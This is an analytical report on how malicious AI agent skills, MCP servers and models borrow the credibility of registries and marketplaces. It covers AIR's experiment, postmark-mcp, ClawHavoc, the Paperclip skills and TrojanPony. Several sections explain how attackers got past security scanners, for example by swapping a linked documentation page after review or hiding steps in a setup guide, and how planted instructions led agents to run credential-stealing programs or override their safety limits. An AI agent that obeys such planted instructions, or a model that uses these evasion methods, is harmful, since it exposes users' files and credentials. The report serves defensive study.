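# Reputation laundering through curated collections of AI components

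## What do collections of AI components hold, and what does a listing promise?

Reputation laundering is the transfer of a collection's credibility to an item that has not earned it. The collections here are services where people share reusable parts of AI systems: trained models, the data behind them, written instructions, and add-ons that let a program send email or search a database. Developers install these parts from strangers every day, and so do AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks for a user. Few of them inspect what they install, and a listing in a well-known collection reassures them, often reasonably. But a listing may mean that engineers tested the item for a week or only that its author uploaded it, and the two kinds of listing can look alike.

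### Components, and the harm a bad one can do

"Component" is the general word for any of these shared parts. The best known is the model, a file or set of files holding the numbers that a program learned during training. A small firm might download one to translate letters from customers abroad. Simply opening such a file can be dangerous. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, saves them by default in a format called pickle, which can hold instructions as well as numbers, so loading the file can run whatever code its author put there. *Pickle Scanning*, a help page from Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest site for sharing models, warns about this and advises people to load models from users and organizations they trust, which leaves them to work out whom to trust. Safetensors, a newer format from the same company, stores only the numbers. This keeps code out, but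 the numbers can also be bad. For example, a model may translate well in general but go wrong on a phrase that its maker chose.

A dataset is a set of examples from which a model learns. The dataset *language-identification*, published by the Hugging Face user papluca, contains 90,000 texts, each labelled as one of twenty languages. A developer could use it to build a program that sorts incoming mail by language. A dataset usually runs no code, so any harm it does comes later, through the model. Transkribus' *Managing Datasets*, a guide for users of a service that reads scanned documents, warns that any mistake in the training pages will teach the model something wrong. If somebody labelled the Bulgarian texts as Portuguese, the mail sorter would send Bulgarian letters to the Portuguese desk. A careless labeller and a malicious one can cause the same fault, and a person who downloads only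 the finished model does not see who labelled the data.

A prompt is text that tells a model how to behave, such as instructions for turning meeting notes into a task list. A bad prompt can slant the model's answers or lead it to mishandle what the user typed.

Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) defines a skill as a folder with a file of instructions that teaches an agent a specific task, along with any scripts or reference material the task needs. A skill might teach an agent how a particular company wants its expense claims filled in. Red Hat's *agent skills explore security threats and controls* (2026) identifies the scripts as a source of risk, since the agent can run them. The instructions are also a risk, because the agent follows them with its user's permissions. If the user can open the payroll folder, so can the agent, and a malicious author can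 try to direct it there. Anthropic created the format, and its documentation, quoted in ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*, strongly recommends using skills "only from trusted sources".

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Gooding (2025), in *MCP Community Begins Work on Official MCP Metaregistry*, a news post for the security vendor Socket, gives sending email and querying databases as typical uses. A malicious MCP server for email could copy every message it handles. The last kind of component, the plugin, is an add-on for a particular AI product and may bundle several skills and servers.

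### Registries, catalogs, marketplaces, lists and aggregators

Collections of components from many authors differ mostly in who decides what goes in. A registry is a service where authors publish components under names that other people's software can use to fetch them. In an open registry, nearly anyone with an account may publish. The Hugging Face Hub is an open registry, as are npm and PyPI, the older registries for JavaScript and Python packages. On the Hub, a component's name begins with its namespace, which identifies the publisher, as in publisher/model.

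A catalog is a selection of components, often hosted elsewhere, that a company offers inside its own product. In a marketplace, outside authors supply the listings, and the operator adds descriptions, rankings, ratings and an install button. A hand-curated list is often just a page of links that one person or a few volunteers maintain. DataHub's *Collections* gathers datasets under topics from football to air pollution, and the site directs anyone who wants to change the list to a GitHub repository.

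Aggregators copy or index listings from other registries without hosting or reviewing the components, but the term's usage varies. In the Model Context Protocol documentation, an aggregator may also add user ratings, download counts and scan results of its own, so two sites called aggregators can differ considerably in the evidence supporting their listings.

The names operators choose are not much help in telling what a collection holds or promises. The JFrog MCP Registry, from a company that sells software supply-chain security, counts here as a catalog because firms use it to control which servers reach their developers' machines. The official MCP Registry holds no program code. Gooding wrote, while volunteers were still planning it, that it would store descriptions that point to packages on npm, PyPI and elsewhere. It confirms who owns a namespace but, according to the Model Context Protocol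 documentation, leaves it to others to scan code, so "official" does not mean that the registry has inspected the code.

### What "curated" can mean

The word "curated" covers at least five different acts, and a page that displays it seldom specifies which.

Someone may have picked the item because it is useful or important. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index from a newsletter on open AI models, lists 817 models under the promise to "curate the models that matter". Even if that judgment of significance is sound, the list may include a file that nobody has checked for security problems. In other collections, staff may have checked the contents. DataHub offers a small core of datasets, such as country codes and airport codes, that it says its own team has checked. It also calls its topic collections "curated", but these are lists of links, so the word describes quite different amounts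 of work on the same website.

A cloud company may admit a model to its catalog after testing that it runs properly on the company's machines. JFrog promises automatic scanning for malicious content and licence problems. The scan results still need judgment, because code found in a model file "is not always malicious", as Hugging Face notes in *Third-party scanner*, its page on JFrog's scanning of the Hub. On many hand-curated lists, the whole procedure is that a contributor proposes a new line and a volunteer accepts, or "merges", it, perhaps after clicking the link.

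Each of these acts has a legitimate use. A list of important models, for example, helps people learn which models researchers are discussing. But the list can mislead people choosing a model if they rely on it to answer a question the curator didn't consider.

### How much there is to check

Agent skills have spread quickly. Anthropic introduced them in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. By 22 October 2026 it counted 1 million published skills, nearly 280 million installations and more than 70 agent platforms that support the format, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. That day it also handed the standard to a foundation, with a proposed roadmap that still listed security guidance for people who write and install skills as future work.

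*Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger count for an earlier date, with 1.43 million public skills by July 2026, nine times as many as three months before. The two counts probably follow different rules about what to include, and copying makes any rule hard to apply. In the set that Jia and colleagues analysed, 58.73% of skills shared a name with at least one other skill. Either count is too large for careful reading by hand. At five minutes each, 1.43 million skills would take one full-time reader about sixty years.

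Reading the skill itself would not be enough, either. Jia and colleagues built a tool that traces what each skill relies on, and found that 8.92% of skills rely on other skills, 15.48% on software packages and 22.25% on outside services. Between 60% and 78% of the security-relevant skill dependencies came only indirectly, through something else the skill used, so a reviewer who read only the top-level skill would have missed them.

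The older collections are large too. At the start of December 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported Hugging Face's latest figures for its Hub (*Hugging Face报告*, 2026): more than 3 million public models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million small applications. People had added about 2 million repositories (the folders that hold these) in the first ten months of the year, or about 6,600 a day.

Downloads on the Hugging Face Hub are concentrated in a small share of its repositories. The analyst firm theCUBE Research reports that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, and that roughly 85.6% of models have had fewer than 200 downloads in total. Hugging Face (2026) had earlier put the share of such little-used models at about half, so its exact size is uncertain. Both sources find heavy concentration, though, and by the company's own count the 200 most popular models took 49.6% of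 downloads. Much of a collection's good reputation comes from a small group of heavily used items, whose many users have had a chance to notice faults. An obscure upload appears under the same logo even though few people have used it.

Attackers do exploit this. *From .pth to p0wned*, by the security vendor Rapid7, describes malicious model files on Hugging Face, and Jia and colleagues found copies of a known malicious skill. Still, most contributions are harmless, and the collections are useful because almost anyone can contribute. Independent developers accounted for 17% of Hugging Face downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025. Much of their work is adapting large models, for example by compressing them to run on an ordinary computer, and users who want such a version often get it from a stranger. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* attributes the growth of open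 AI to lower costs, narrowing gaps in performance and a wish for more control over how AI works. A collection that admitted only components its staff had examined in detail would be safer, but it would lack most of these contributions.

### When a listing launders reputation

Reputation laundering occurs when three conditions hold together:

1. The collection has earned credibility.
2. Nobody has checked the item for the quality in question.
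3. The chooser reads the collection's credibility as evidence that the item has that quality.

Suppose a cloud company with a deserved reputation for reliability lists a translation model after confirming that it runs on the company's hardware. A clinic sees the listing and concludes that the model is accurate enough for letters to patients. The company checked the model honestly, but not for accuracy on medical text. If the clinic had first tested the model on a hundred old letters, there would have been no reputation laundering, because the evidence would have come from the model itself. Laundering also can't happen through a collection that nobody has heard of, because it has no reputation to pass on.

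Unlike money launderers, nobody in this story intends to deceive. A hobbyist who uploads a clumsy skill to a respected marketplace may not realize that the surroundings make it look better than it is. The chooser need not be a person. Gooding quotes Mahesh Murag of Anthropic on an agent that lacks a tool, searches the registry, finds an official server, installs it and continues its task. For such an agent, the third condition depends only on the rule it uses to pick from the results.

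*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how AI agents hand work to one another, distinguishes reputation from trust. Reputation is an agent's track record, which anyone can look up and check. Trust is a private threshold for how good that record must be before a particular person hands over a particular task. Applied to components, this means that a file uploaded this morning has almost no reputation. Someone who installs it because of the site that lists it is applying their threshold to the site's record instead of the file's.

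*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which trust scores multiply along a chain and never exceed 1, so the result can never be higher than any of its parts. A skill's effective score is its own score times the lowest score among everything it depends on, so a skill at 0.9 that relies on a library at 0.3 ends up at 0.27. The model covers dependencies, not listings, but the same caution could apply to both. Someone who trusts an unexamined item as much as the collection around it is in effect counting the 0.9 and ignoring the 0.3.

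Researchers also use "reputation laundering" in a related sense, for agents that carry a good record from one kind of work into another. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) studies groups of agents in which a program assigns each task to the agent with the best record for it. Because there is little data on any single ability, the program fills the gaps with the agent's record on other abilities, and an attacker can build a good record in one kind of work to win another. Such an agent relies on its own reputation, whereas a component in a collection borrows other people's.

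Three other tricks often accompany the laundering of a collection's reputation, but each can also occur without it. Faking popularity means inventing the evidence for it, for instance by buying stars or inflating a download count. *TrustFlow* (2026), a proposal for ranking agents in a marketplace, also lists reputation laundering separately from fake identities and rings of accounts that vote for each other. Impersonation means posing as a particular publisher. An attacker may register a name that resembles a well-known one (typosquatting) or simply write "official" in a skill's description, which anyone can do unless the marketplace prevents it, according to ramimac.me. Many skills share names, however, so a shared name alone proves little. In an account takeover, the attacker gains control of a trusted publisher's account, so the component carries the publisher's real name but comes from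 the attacker.

The distinction matters in practice because fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. Even if a marketplace deleted every purchased star, confirmed every publisher's identity and protected every account against theft, an honest author's untested skill would still look safer there than in a folder on the author's own website.

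## How does a component borrow the standing of its collection?

"The Story of Skills", published by the security firm AIR on 22 June 2026, describes how the firm spread its own agent skill through someone else's well-regarded collection. Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo report that the preparation took less than an hour and that the skill ended up running on about 26,000 agents. AIR sells protection against this kind of attack, so its numbers warrant caution, but the report describes each step, and some of the steps left traces that other people can inspect.

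### What AIR did

AIR named the skill brand-landingpage and presented it as a way to build a landing page with Stitch, Google's design tool, after an interview about the user's brand. According to the security news site The Hacker News, AIR aimed the skill at people without technical training and set out to collect GitHub stars and a clean result from a security scanner, two trust signals that people choosing a skill read as evidence of quality or safety.

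GitHub is a site where programmers store and share code, and users can star any repository they like or want to find again. A new repository from an unknown author has no stars. AIR got around this by sending a pull request, a proposal to add or change files, to add brand-landingpage to a marketplace repository with about 36,000 stars and 156 skills. A maintainer merged it a few days later. GitHub counts stars for a repository as a whole, so a site that lists brand-landingpage can show all of them on the skill's own page. skills.sh's *brand landingpage*, a listing in a public registry of skills, shows 42,300 stars, the repository's total by then, next to the skill's install count.

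AIR tried scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and the ones built into skills.sh. All of them examine the files in the package, and AIR took advantage of this to get the clean scan. The files of brand-landingpage contained nothing harmful. For the Stitch setup, they directed the agent to a documentation page on the web, at an address that contained the word "stitch" but belonged to AIR. At that stage the address led to Google's real documentation. Every scanner marked the skill as safe.

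AIR then ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the documentation page with one that directed agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which used the addresses to count the agents it had reached. AIR reported that some of these agents were on corporate accounts. In The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, AIR adds that a real attacker could have used the same access to read files, move data or reach a company's internal systems.

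### What other people can confirm

Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, a blog post for a company that sells AI training and consulting, checked AIR's report against the pull request, its review and the file on GitHub. On 23 September, three months after AIR's announcement, the file was still in the repository. Hoppe found no malicious line in it. Each instruction was one a good author might write for a new toolkit. The only fault was the address, because Google hosts Stitch elsewhere. A reviewer who did not already know the correct address would have had no reason to question the file, which makes the maintainer's approval easier to understand.

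Because the skill is still listed, whoever controls the address decides what a new user's agent will read there. If AIR let the domain lapse, the next person to register it would gain the same influence over every agent that still had the skill.

GitHub's records can't show what AIR's web server delivered on a given day or how many agents acted on it. AIR is the only source for the figure of 26,000, the corporate accounts, and the claim that it could have taken full control of every agent. The public install counts are compatible with AIR's figure but don't confirm it. The skills.sh page lists 39,900 installs, and Vibe Index's *brand-landingpage* (2026), an aggregator page, lists 30,624. But people sometimes install a skill without running it, or install it several times, and fetching the whole repository at once may have raised the count of every skill in it.

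AIR's harmless payload, a script that collects an email address, was also an easy test. The result suggests that agents would follow the changed page, but an agent might refuse a script that searched for passwords, or a company's security software might block it. AIR did not test such a script.

The claim about scanners covers only the ones AIR tested. The Hacker News's list of them does not include ClawHub, a registry that runs its own scanner. ClawHub's *Brand Frontend* (2026) records that on 19 April 2026 this scanner marked a closely similar Stitch skill "suspicious", with medium confidence. The stated reason was that the skill expected packages and a credential that its listing did not declare. Nothing on the page connects that skill to AIR, but the verdict suggests that a scanner with different rules might have objected to brand-landingpage.

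AIR also had a commercial reason to tell a striking story. Its write-up ends with a pitch for a managed skill marketplace it was launching. On 3 September, Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* on the firm's funding and its product, which evaluates skills, plugins and MCP servers. Hoppe's findings nevertheless support the most relevant part of AIR's account, that a skill with a false address entered a respected collection and stayed there.

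### Four routes from the collection to the component

Brand-landingpage gained credibility by four routes.

A component most visibly borrows standing when a listing shows the whole collection's score beside it. Someone who sees the skill brand-landingpage next to 42,300 stars may infer that tens of thousands of people have tried it and liked it. The count is accurate, but it belongs to the repository, and people who starred the repository before the skill was merged were not judging the skill. Vibe Index's page for the skill also describes the whole collection, a suite of 185 agents and 153 skills, under the heading "What it does". Skills commonly share a star count. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) gathered 125,928 skills from 9,431 repositories through skills.sh, an average of about 13 skills per repository. At least one scanner flagged 21.44% of the skills from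 repositories with more than 1,000 stars, against 19.29% of all skills. Most flags are false alarms, so these rates reveal little about danger, but they give no sign that skills from highly starred repositories are safer. A skill's own popularity may be better evidence. The rate was 16.16% for skills with more than 1,000 installs, and *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), by researchers at the security vendor Snyk, found almost no critical problems among the top 100 skills on skills.sh.

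A badge can mislead even when it sits on the right item, because people may read a check for one property as a check for another. Tessl, another site that lists brand-landingpage, gives it 16 out of 16 for "validation". The test covers structure and formatting, and the skill presumably deserves the mark, but someone who wants to know whether the skill is safe may take the perfect score as an answer, although the test doesn't cover safety. Skillstore's *brand-landingpage* includes a security score and names "claude" as the auditor. Claude is Anthropic's AI model, so a hurried reader could conclude that Anthropic's staff had inspected the skill. Even a security badge can cover less than its reader supposes. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026) records that a scanner gave a "Pass" on 23 April 2026 to a skill of the same name under another account. The report lists the link to the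 outside page but describes the address as "the vendor's domain". Hoppe traced the same address to AIR, so the skill was most likely an earlier copy of AIR's, though the report does not mention the firm. The scanner had apparently judged the link plausible for a design skill, but a reader of "Pass" could easily assume that somebody had confirmed who owned the address. The green check mark in Google's model catalog raises a similar question about what was checked.

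A component can also keep its credibility after the version that earned it has changed. Brand-landingpage passed its scans and gathered users while the linked page was genuine. Someone who installed it later could reason that scanners had cleared it and that thousands of people had used it without trouble, but both facts concerned the earlier page. The scan result and install count stay on display even after the page changes. This is a post-review change, an alteration to a component, or to something it fetches, after somebody has checked it. The change can occur in the component's own files, as with the look-alike skills in The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, which stayed clean until they had built up installs. It can also be a change of owner. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub repositories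 whose names a stranger could have claimed, and one of those skills had 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the account names to prevent this. Pinning, which The Hacker News recommends, guards against some of these changes by fixing an installation to one exact version, identified by a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the content. It would not have stopped AIR, which altered the web page and left the file alone.

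Collections copy from one another, and each copy can look like an independent endorsement. Brand-landingpage also appears in Claude Marketplaces' *Brand Landingpage*, an automatically updated directory that adds a favourable "Editor's Note", and in a directory of MCP servers, under the title *brand-landingpage*. A person who finds the skill on six sites may infer that six curators chose it. But at least five of the six name the same repository as their source, so the original merge is the only human decision that the listings clearly reflect. Some listings may involve no curator's decision at all. Holzbauer and colleagues explain that skills.sh adds a skill when someone installs it with the site's own command-line tool and usage reporting is on. Suppose that each checker misses one bad skill in five. Six independent checkers would all miss the same bad skill about once in 15,600 cases, but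 if five of them copied the first, the group would still miss one in five. The real case falls somewhere between, since Tessl and Skillstore ran their own tests, but they tested the same text with the same plausible address and so were likely to make the same mistake.

Developers copy skills as readily as websites copy listings. In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) used the dated history of skill files on GitHub to trace who copied from whom. Half of those files are exact copies of another file. One skill, a set of web design guidelines, reached 972 repositories through 12 generations of copying. Developers copied whole catalogs, in bundles or in bulk, far more often than they picked a single skill, so a skill's presence in hundreds of repositories may reflect very few judgments about that skill.

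Seddik also found that only 20.9% of copies followed a later edit to their source. If the marketplace deleted brand-landingpage, most copies elsewhere would probably remain. For the same reason, a malicious edit to the original file would reach few of the existing copies. This does not protect against AIR's method, because every exact copy contains the link, so one change to the web page alters what all of them do.

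### How often attackers use these routes

AIR's experiment is good evidence that the routes exist and that a small firm can use them together on a real collection, even if the true number of agents was far below 26,000. There is separate evidence that the scanners are weak. According to The Hacker News, the security firm Trail of Bits got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh three weeks before AIR's report.

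One test by a firm that wanted it to succeed can't show how often criminals do the same, but some do. The Hacker News describes real campaigns that had for months kept the submitted skill clean and placed the harmful part on an outside site. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) relays a later AIR report of malicious code in 487 public repositories, most of them copies, and of one malicious skill still listed on skills.sh with three passed audits. These reports cover only what investigators happened to find, so nobody can turn the counts into a rate without knowing how many skills they examined and how many malicious ones they missed.

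Holzbauer and colleagues come closest to measuring how common reputation laundering is. They took 2,887 cases in which both Cisco's scanner and a second analyser, built on an OpenAI model, had flagged a skill, and compared each skill with the repository around it. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This is strong evidence that most alarms are false, but it is a poor guide to how common reputation laundering is, because the sample excluded skills that passed Cisco's scanner, as brand-landingpage did.

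The method Holzbauer and colleagues used to score repositories might well clear a malicious skill in a popular marketplace. Part of the score rewarded a repository's age, activity and popularity, and an unknown author whose skill is merged into a marketplace with 36,000 stars acquires all three at once. A larger part rewarded a good match between the skill and the project around it, and a general marketplace of skills is a good match for almost any subject. The researchers acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could hide malicious behaviour behind documentation and code that look benign.

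A better estimate would need copies of the pages that skills link to, saved at the time of review and again later. Seddik's history covers changes to skill files but not to the pages they link to. Jia and colleagues found that more than a fifth of skills rely on outside services, which gives some idea of how much would need monitoring.

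## What has happened in registries of agent skills and tools?

AIR's experimental skill collected only email addresses. By the time the firm described it in June 2026, real attackers had been putting harmful components into similar collections for at least nine months. Security firms found most of the known cases. Their reports describe in detail how each attack worked but contain much less evidence on how many people it harmed.

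### An email tool that behaved well at first

The first confirmed malicious MCP server, postmark-mcp, was reported in September 2025. Companies use Postmark to send email such as password resets and receipts. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, was developing an MCP server on GitHub so that AI agents could send email through Postmark. According to *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025), a post by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, another developer copied the code and uploaded it to npm under the same name.

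For about 15 versions the copy did the same job as the original. Then a new version added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the attacker controlled. The emails still reached the right people, and the line had no disguise that a scanner might have flagged. The security firm Koi reported the change on 25 September. Semgrep gives no date for the altered version, so its account doesn't show how long the copying went on.

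The publisher's account looked ordinary and linked to a GitHub profile with a photograph, several projects and a steady record of work. Semgrep interprets the many clean versions as preparation, since developers tend to avoid packages that are new or have few downloads. The same record would fit a developer who started out honest and later turned malicious, and Semgrep concedes that the motive will probably never be known. The motive makes little difference to users, because someone who read the earlier versions line by line could have correctly approved them and still received the bad one as a routine update.

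Anyone who used ActiveCampaign's own code from GitHub avoided the attack. GitHub, which owns npm, announced reforms after other attacks that month, but they would probably not have helped here. They include two-factor logins and trusted publishing, in which a known build process uploads a package with a short-lived credential instead of a stored password. Both protect publishers from account theft, but as far as anyone knows, this publisher was using their own account.

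### ClawHub before and after scanning

OpenClaw is an AI agent that runs on its user's computer, where it can open files, run commands and use the network. It spread quickly, and *ClawdPwned*, an audit of its skills, reports that it passed 141,000 GitHub stars. Most users find those skills on ClawHub, its public marketplace. At the start of February 2026, ClawHub was weeks old, held 2,857 skills and did not yet screen them.

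Koi (2026), which sells companies control over the software their employees install, audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of these to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Most of the malicious skills posed as things people commonly look for. Koi counted 111 that offered cryptocurrency tools, 57 that offered help with YouTube videos, 28 that offered to keep software up to date, and 29 with names close to ClawHub's own, to catch users who mistyped it. The documentation looked professional and told users they had to install another program for the skill to work. On a Mac, that program stole saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

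Very few accounts were behind all this. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026), a post by a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, linked 314 malicious skills to one ClawHub user, about a tenth of all the skills it had analysed. VirusTotal and Koi list the same two malicious programs by hash, so their counts almost certainly overlap. *ClawdPwned* judged only 49 of 2,556 skills likely to be malicious, but one account accounts for two of its five named examples.

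An account with more than 300 skills on a registry a few weeks old is easy to notice when the listings are sorted by publisher, but each skill on its own was much harder to spot. VirusTotal's example posed as a Yahoo Finance tool, and no antivirus engine flagged it because the file held almost no code and the danger was in the written setup steps. VirusTotal's new feature, which uses a Google AI model to summarize what a skill does, did catch it. VirusTotal's post advertises that feature, but its explanation of why the older engines failed is convincing on its own.

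Koi gave its list to ClawHub's security team, and ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal and a tool called ClawScan and blocking downloads of any they flagged. Meanwhile, the registry was growing quickly. By 16 February it had more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones, some disguised as security scanners. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (2026), which covered ClawHub and skills.sh, reported that several malicious skills were still live when it was published.

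Unit 42 (2026), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, then looked at what got through between February and May. It isn't a wholly separate witness, since Palo Alto Networks now offers Koi's product as one of its own. It found five malicious skills that users could still download:

- Two posed as assistants for TradingView, a service for people who follow the markets, and installed programs that steal data from Macs. Their setup steps followed the ClawHavoc pattern, which more than 300 earlier skills had used. ClawHub's automatic audit had given one of them a "Pass" and had reached no verdict on the other.
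- One was an early-wave skill in an unusually large file, which many scanners would skip. JFrog had described it publicly in March. In mid-May it was still available, and VirusTotal still rated it clean.
- One offered advice on banks, brokers and currency exchanges. Before answering any question it fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's website, and it recommended them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time.
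- One had its users' agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's digital wallet to launch a new token. The operator could buy first at the lowest price and sell later to outsiders who took the agents' activity for real demand.

OpenClaw banned the accounts and deleted all five skills. Fadilpašić (2026) covered the findings on 25 June in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*. By then ClawHub had announced that NVIDIA's scanner would check its skills, but the announcement came too late for Unit 42 to judge the scanner's effect.

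Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined, so the five that got through cannot show how well the scanning worked. Screening may have stopped hundreds of others. But the TradingView pair suggests that ClawHub had not set up its scanners to detect the trick that had prompted the scanning. The skill that JFrog reported shows a different weakness, since it was still available in mid-May despite a well-known firm's public warning in March. The last two on the list are harder for any malware scanner to catch because neither needs to install a harmful program. A commission link is ordinary code, and only someone who read the advice and asked who profited from it would object.

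Scanning also made at least one malicious listing look more trustworthy. In January, a malicious skill on ClawHub had only the marketplace's name to recommend it, but in May one of the TradingView skills also had a "Pass" from a scan.

### One author, 85 brands

Bulk publishing also happened outside ClawHub. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two aggregators that index skills on GitHub without vetting them. They searched the skills for suspicious patterns and ran the 4,287 that matched in sealed test environments containing fake passwords. Two researchers then reviewed the 762 that did something alarming and confirmed 157 as malicious. One actor had made 85 of those (54.1%).

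This actor built the 85 skills from a template. Each impersonated a different brand, across 15 sectors including financial services and health care. Twenty-six lines were identical in every skill, including an assurance that the skill never transmitted the user's credentials. The actor adapted the visible parts to each brand but left the hidden manipulation mostly unchanged, so each new brand took little extra work.

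Other attackers in the set copied a single good skill. One kept 98.3% of the text of a skill for making slide presentations and added three lines that led the agent to upload the user's files. Another skill offered help with email and sent the attacker a hidden copy of every message, much as postmark-mcp had done. A third posed as a tool for making AI more truthful and used that role to override the agent's safety limits.

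The 54.1% figure is a share of confirmed skills, and Liu and colleagues have no count of how many people installed each one, so the 85 could account for most of the victims or hardly any. Their method was also more likely to find this kind of attacker. Of the 85 skills, 83 paired the same two techniques, which only 5 of the other 72 did, so a test that caught one was likely to catch the rest. An author whose malicious code did not run right away was more likely to escape. When the researchers rechecked a sample of the suspicious skills they had not confirmed, 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired during the 60-second test. There are therefore probably more distinct attackers than the confirmed set suggests, and the one actor's share of all malicious skills is probably lower.

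The researchers reported all 157 skills, and the maintainers removed or delisted every one, but for about three months before that users had no way to tell these skills from honest ones. When an aggregator delists a skill, the files may also remain on GitHub. Liu and colleagues point out that registries could easily have caught the largest campaign by comparing new skills with one another as they arrived. The comparison would have shown 26 lines shared across 85 supposedly unrelated companies.

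### The same attacker on two registries

In July 2026, one attacker published on both skills.sh, a young registry run by the web hosting company Vercel, and PyPI, a much older one, within the same few weeks. This allows an unusually direct comparison between the two. *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, by Zenity Labs, a firm that sells security for AI agents, reconstructs the dates from public records.

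The attacker targeted Paperclip, a popular AI tool that comes with a set of skills. On 2 July the attacker set up a GitHub organization with a name close to the real one and copied the whole project into it. By 5 July, skills.sh was listing the copied skills, which were still identical to the originals, and one showed 2,264 installs. The attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the project on 6 July, then changed the skills on 11 July by putting an altered setup guide in seven folders. An agent that followed the guide would run a program that searched more than 100 places on the computer for passwords and access keys. That day the leading copied skill was eighth on the skills.sh trending list.

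After 11 July, each of the main skill files described a legitimate task. The harmful steps were in the separate guide, which the agent opened only if it had to install or start Paperclip. The skills also referred to one another, so an agent could start with one that contained nothing harmful and still reach the guide. The guide presented the attacker's copy as the only supported version and steered agents away from the genuine package.

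The skills trended on and off through the month. Zenity Labs came across them late on 1 August, while testing a batch of skills for a conference talk. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but the altered guide had been in place for three weeks, and copies may remain in other repositories and on users' machines.

By then skills.sh was displaying more than 1.7 million installs for the family. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, published on 7 August, put "1.7 million downloads" in its headline, which a reader could easily take for 1.7 million victims. Zenity Labs says it does not know the number of victims. The counter records installs, so one person can add to it many times, and the total combines several skills from the same project. Some individual skills showed nearly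 300,000 installs. If people usually installed the six leading skills together, 1.7 million would be roughly 280,000 installs of the set, and nobody knows how many of those were automated or the attacker's own. Installing the skills was also not enough to cause harm, since the agent had to reach the altered guide or run the copied software.

The same attacker fared much worse on PyPI. On 13 July they uploaded a package that imitated Browser Use, another AI tool, and contained a password-stealing program. Defenders spotted it in under two hours, and Amazon's scanning service and the researcher Kamil Mańkowski reported it. On 20 July the attacker tried again with a package named after Paperclip. This time the public source code was harmless, but the package came from a different, malicious file that the attacker had uploaded by hand. It reached PyPI through trusted publishing, a secure upload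 method that worked as designed but did not prevent the attack. Mańkowski reported that package within the hour.

The gap between two hours and three weeks fits the idea that PyPI gets scrutiny that skills.sh lacked. After years of attacks, outside firms and volunteers watch new PyPI uploads closely. But several other differences could explain part of the gap.

The attacks took different forms. Each PyPI package contained the program that did the stealing, which conventional scanners are built to find. The skills contained written directions for fetching it from elsewhere, and they were harmless at first. A watcher who checked only new items would have caught both packages and missed the skills. If this difference is the main reason, moving PyPI's watchers to skills.sh would help only if they also learned to read instructions and recheck old listings.

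The two PyPI results are also not fully independent. Both packages sent stolen data to the same web address, so whoever studied the first could have recognized the second. Zenity Labs wrote about these skills because they had stayed listed. If skills.sh had removed another attacker's listing within an hour, it would probably not have made the news. Two packages and one family of skills, all from one attacker, make a good case study but aren't enough to estimate a typical detection time for either registry.

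Even the fast detections may have protected fewer people than their speed suggests. PyPI recorded downloads of both packages until 26 July, almost two weeks after defenders had spotted the first. Zenity Labs does not say who downloaded them, and some downloads may have come from automated copying services, but detecting a bad package does not by itself stop users from downloading it.

Whichever explanation is right, the altered setup guide on skills.sh pointed to the same web address as the first PyPI package. If someone had searched the skills and their supporting files for that address on 13 July, they could have found the attack two days after it began instead of three weeks. The people watching PyPI would have had to send the address to the people running skills.sh.

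### Copies that outlive their author

The newest campaign, which AIR calls TrojanPony, began in the same month and lasted longer. It accounts for the 487 repositories with malicious code that the firm reported on 26 November. The attacker published "improved" versions of popular skills, which worked like the originals but also installed a password-stealing program on Windows computers. In this case the skills themselves contained the program, disguised behind a genuine, signed updater from the text editor Notepad++.

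The attacker's account is no longer on GitHub, but 413 copies made from it remain there. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) breaks down the other repositories in AIR's count. Fifty-one offered a fake version of the video game GTA VI, three contained fraudulent desktop apps, and 20 belonged to an honest developer. ThreatRoundup reports that the attacker got into those 20 with a stolen access token and that one of them had 3,300 stars. Five of the malicious repositories had a total of 2,482 stars, a number AIR suspects the attacker inflated.

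On 29 November, Zahn found that the fake skill with three passed audits was still on skills.sh, next to an install command (*Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*). The account behind it was gone, so the command may no longer have worked, but the page still showed the passes three days after AIR published its warning. Vercel had removed the Paperclip skills in less than 12 hours, so the delay here may have more to do with whether anyone had told the company directly.

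### Laundering or impersonation?

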